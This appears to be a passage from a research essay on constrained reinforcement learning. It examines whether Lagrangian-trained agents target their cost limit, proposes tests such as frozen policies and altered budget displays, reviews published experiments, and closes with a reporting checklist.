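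Most likely, the multiplier let cost rise with the limit, and the agents often failed to turn the extra cost into reward. Tests at the published limits can't rule out aiming, because at all of those limits an agent could probably still gain reward by incurring more cost. The limits that Spoor and colleagues recommend for future tests have the same problem, at least on Goal, where they suggest 15 and 40. An unconstrained agent has a cost of about 48 there, so both limits would still constrain it.

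### A training loop that aims and a policy that doesn't

None of these explanations requires the policy to represent the limit of 400. In these experiments, the limit appears only in the training program, where the multiplier update uses it. Deleting it after training would not change the robot's behavior.

The published costs also describe the training loop more than any one policy, because each averages over many policies from the end of training. While the multiplier is above zero, the gradient update holds that kind of average near the limit, so the method almost guarantees that cost rises one for one with the limit.

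A training loop can even aim for a limit when the extra cost brings no extra reward. Fan and colleagues' update could train the warehouse robot to idle on the oil until its cost reached 60. The robot's behaviour would change with the limit, as an aimer's would, but the trained policy would only have learned to idle for ten steps.

Freezing the policy after training and then raising every cost distinguishes a policy with a fixed habit from one that seeks the target itself. The policy with a fixed habit goes over the limit, and only further training brings it back. A policy that seeks the target would return to the limit with its weights frozen, but it needs information about its own costs, such as a display of the remaining budget.

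If the policy has such a display, the tester can make it show a false number. Suppose the robot has a budget of 60 and has taken all ten useful shortcuts, so the display shows 10 left. The tester raises it to 30 and changes nothing else. A spender carries on as before, while an aimer increases its time on the oil. The timing matters because a spender would also react if useful shortcuts remained.

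Some systems combine a policy that receives its budget with a loop that keeps running during deployment. In the in-context experiments of Kwon and colleagues, a network with fixed weights receives the remaining budget at every step. A separate Lagrange multiplier makes actions with high predicted cost less likely, and it continues to adjust after each episode during deployment. The experimenters tested the network alone by holding the multiplier at zero. On Ant, switching the multiplier on reduced the share of episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4%, but raised the average excess from 1.56 to 2.23. These figures average over many budgets, so they don't show whether the network's cost followed the budget it received.

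Even a careful test may leave two goals equally plausible. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives an example from a small grid world where the agent earns reward anywhere in a goal region. When the region was four squares long, the best policy always went to the same part of it, so it did just as well on a narrower goal that covered only the nearer squares. Likewise, a robot whose total cost always ends at 25 fits both "at most 25" and "exactly 25" as long as incurring more cost would earn more reward.

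### The closest published tests

A limited search found no study that runs the whole procedure. Tomilin and colleagues came closest, training PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return by much more than loosening it to 35 increased it, as expected from the concave curve of best returns.

Two of the paper's tasks, at the easiest level, could reveal an aimer because even unconstrained PPO stayed below the usual cost limit of 25. Its cost was 20.2 on the low-ceiling task and 15.0 on the walking task. The seven other algorithms ended between 4.9 and 17.3 on the first and between 6.2 and 17.7 on the second. None drifted up to 25, which is fairly good evidence that these methods don't aim. But this evidence comes from a single limit, and the paper doesn't separately discuss the results on these tasks at a limit of 35.

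*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots reward and cost over a range of budgets at run time to compare how methods trade off reward and safety. This is the right kind of plot for policies that receive a budget. One method had an average cost of about 6 with a budget of 1, so its cost was clearly not following the budget. To test for aiming, the plot would need to include budgets beyond the point where extra cost is useful.

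### Reporting checklist

A report on a trained agent should include:

- the true limit, the limit used in training, and any margin that changed during training;
- whether the limit applies to average cost, the worst episodes, every episode or every step;
- whether the policy receives the limit or its remaining budget as an input;
- the cost and return of an unconstrained agent on the same task;
- the cost and return of each frozen policy at each limit, with every seed shown;
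- the multiplier's starting value, its final value and whether it reached zero;
- the share of episodes over the true limit, the average excess, and the average cost of the worst tenth;
- the same cost figures under changed conditions, and with any shield switched on and off.
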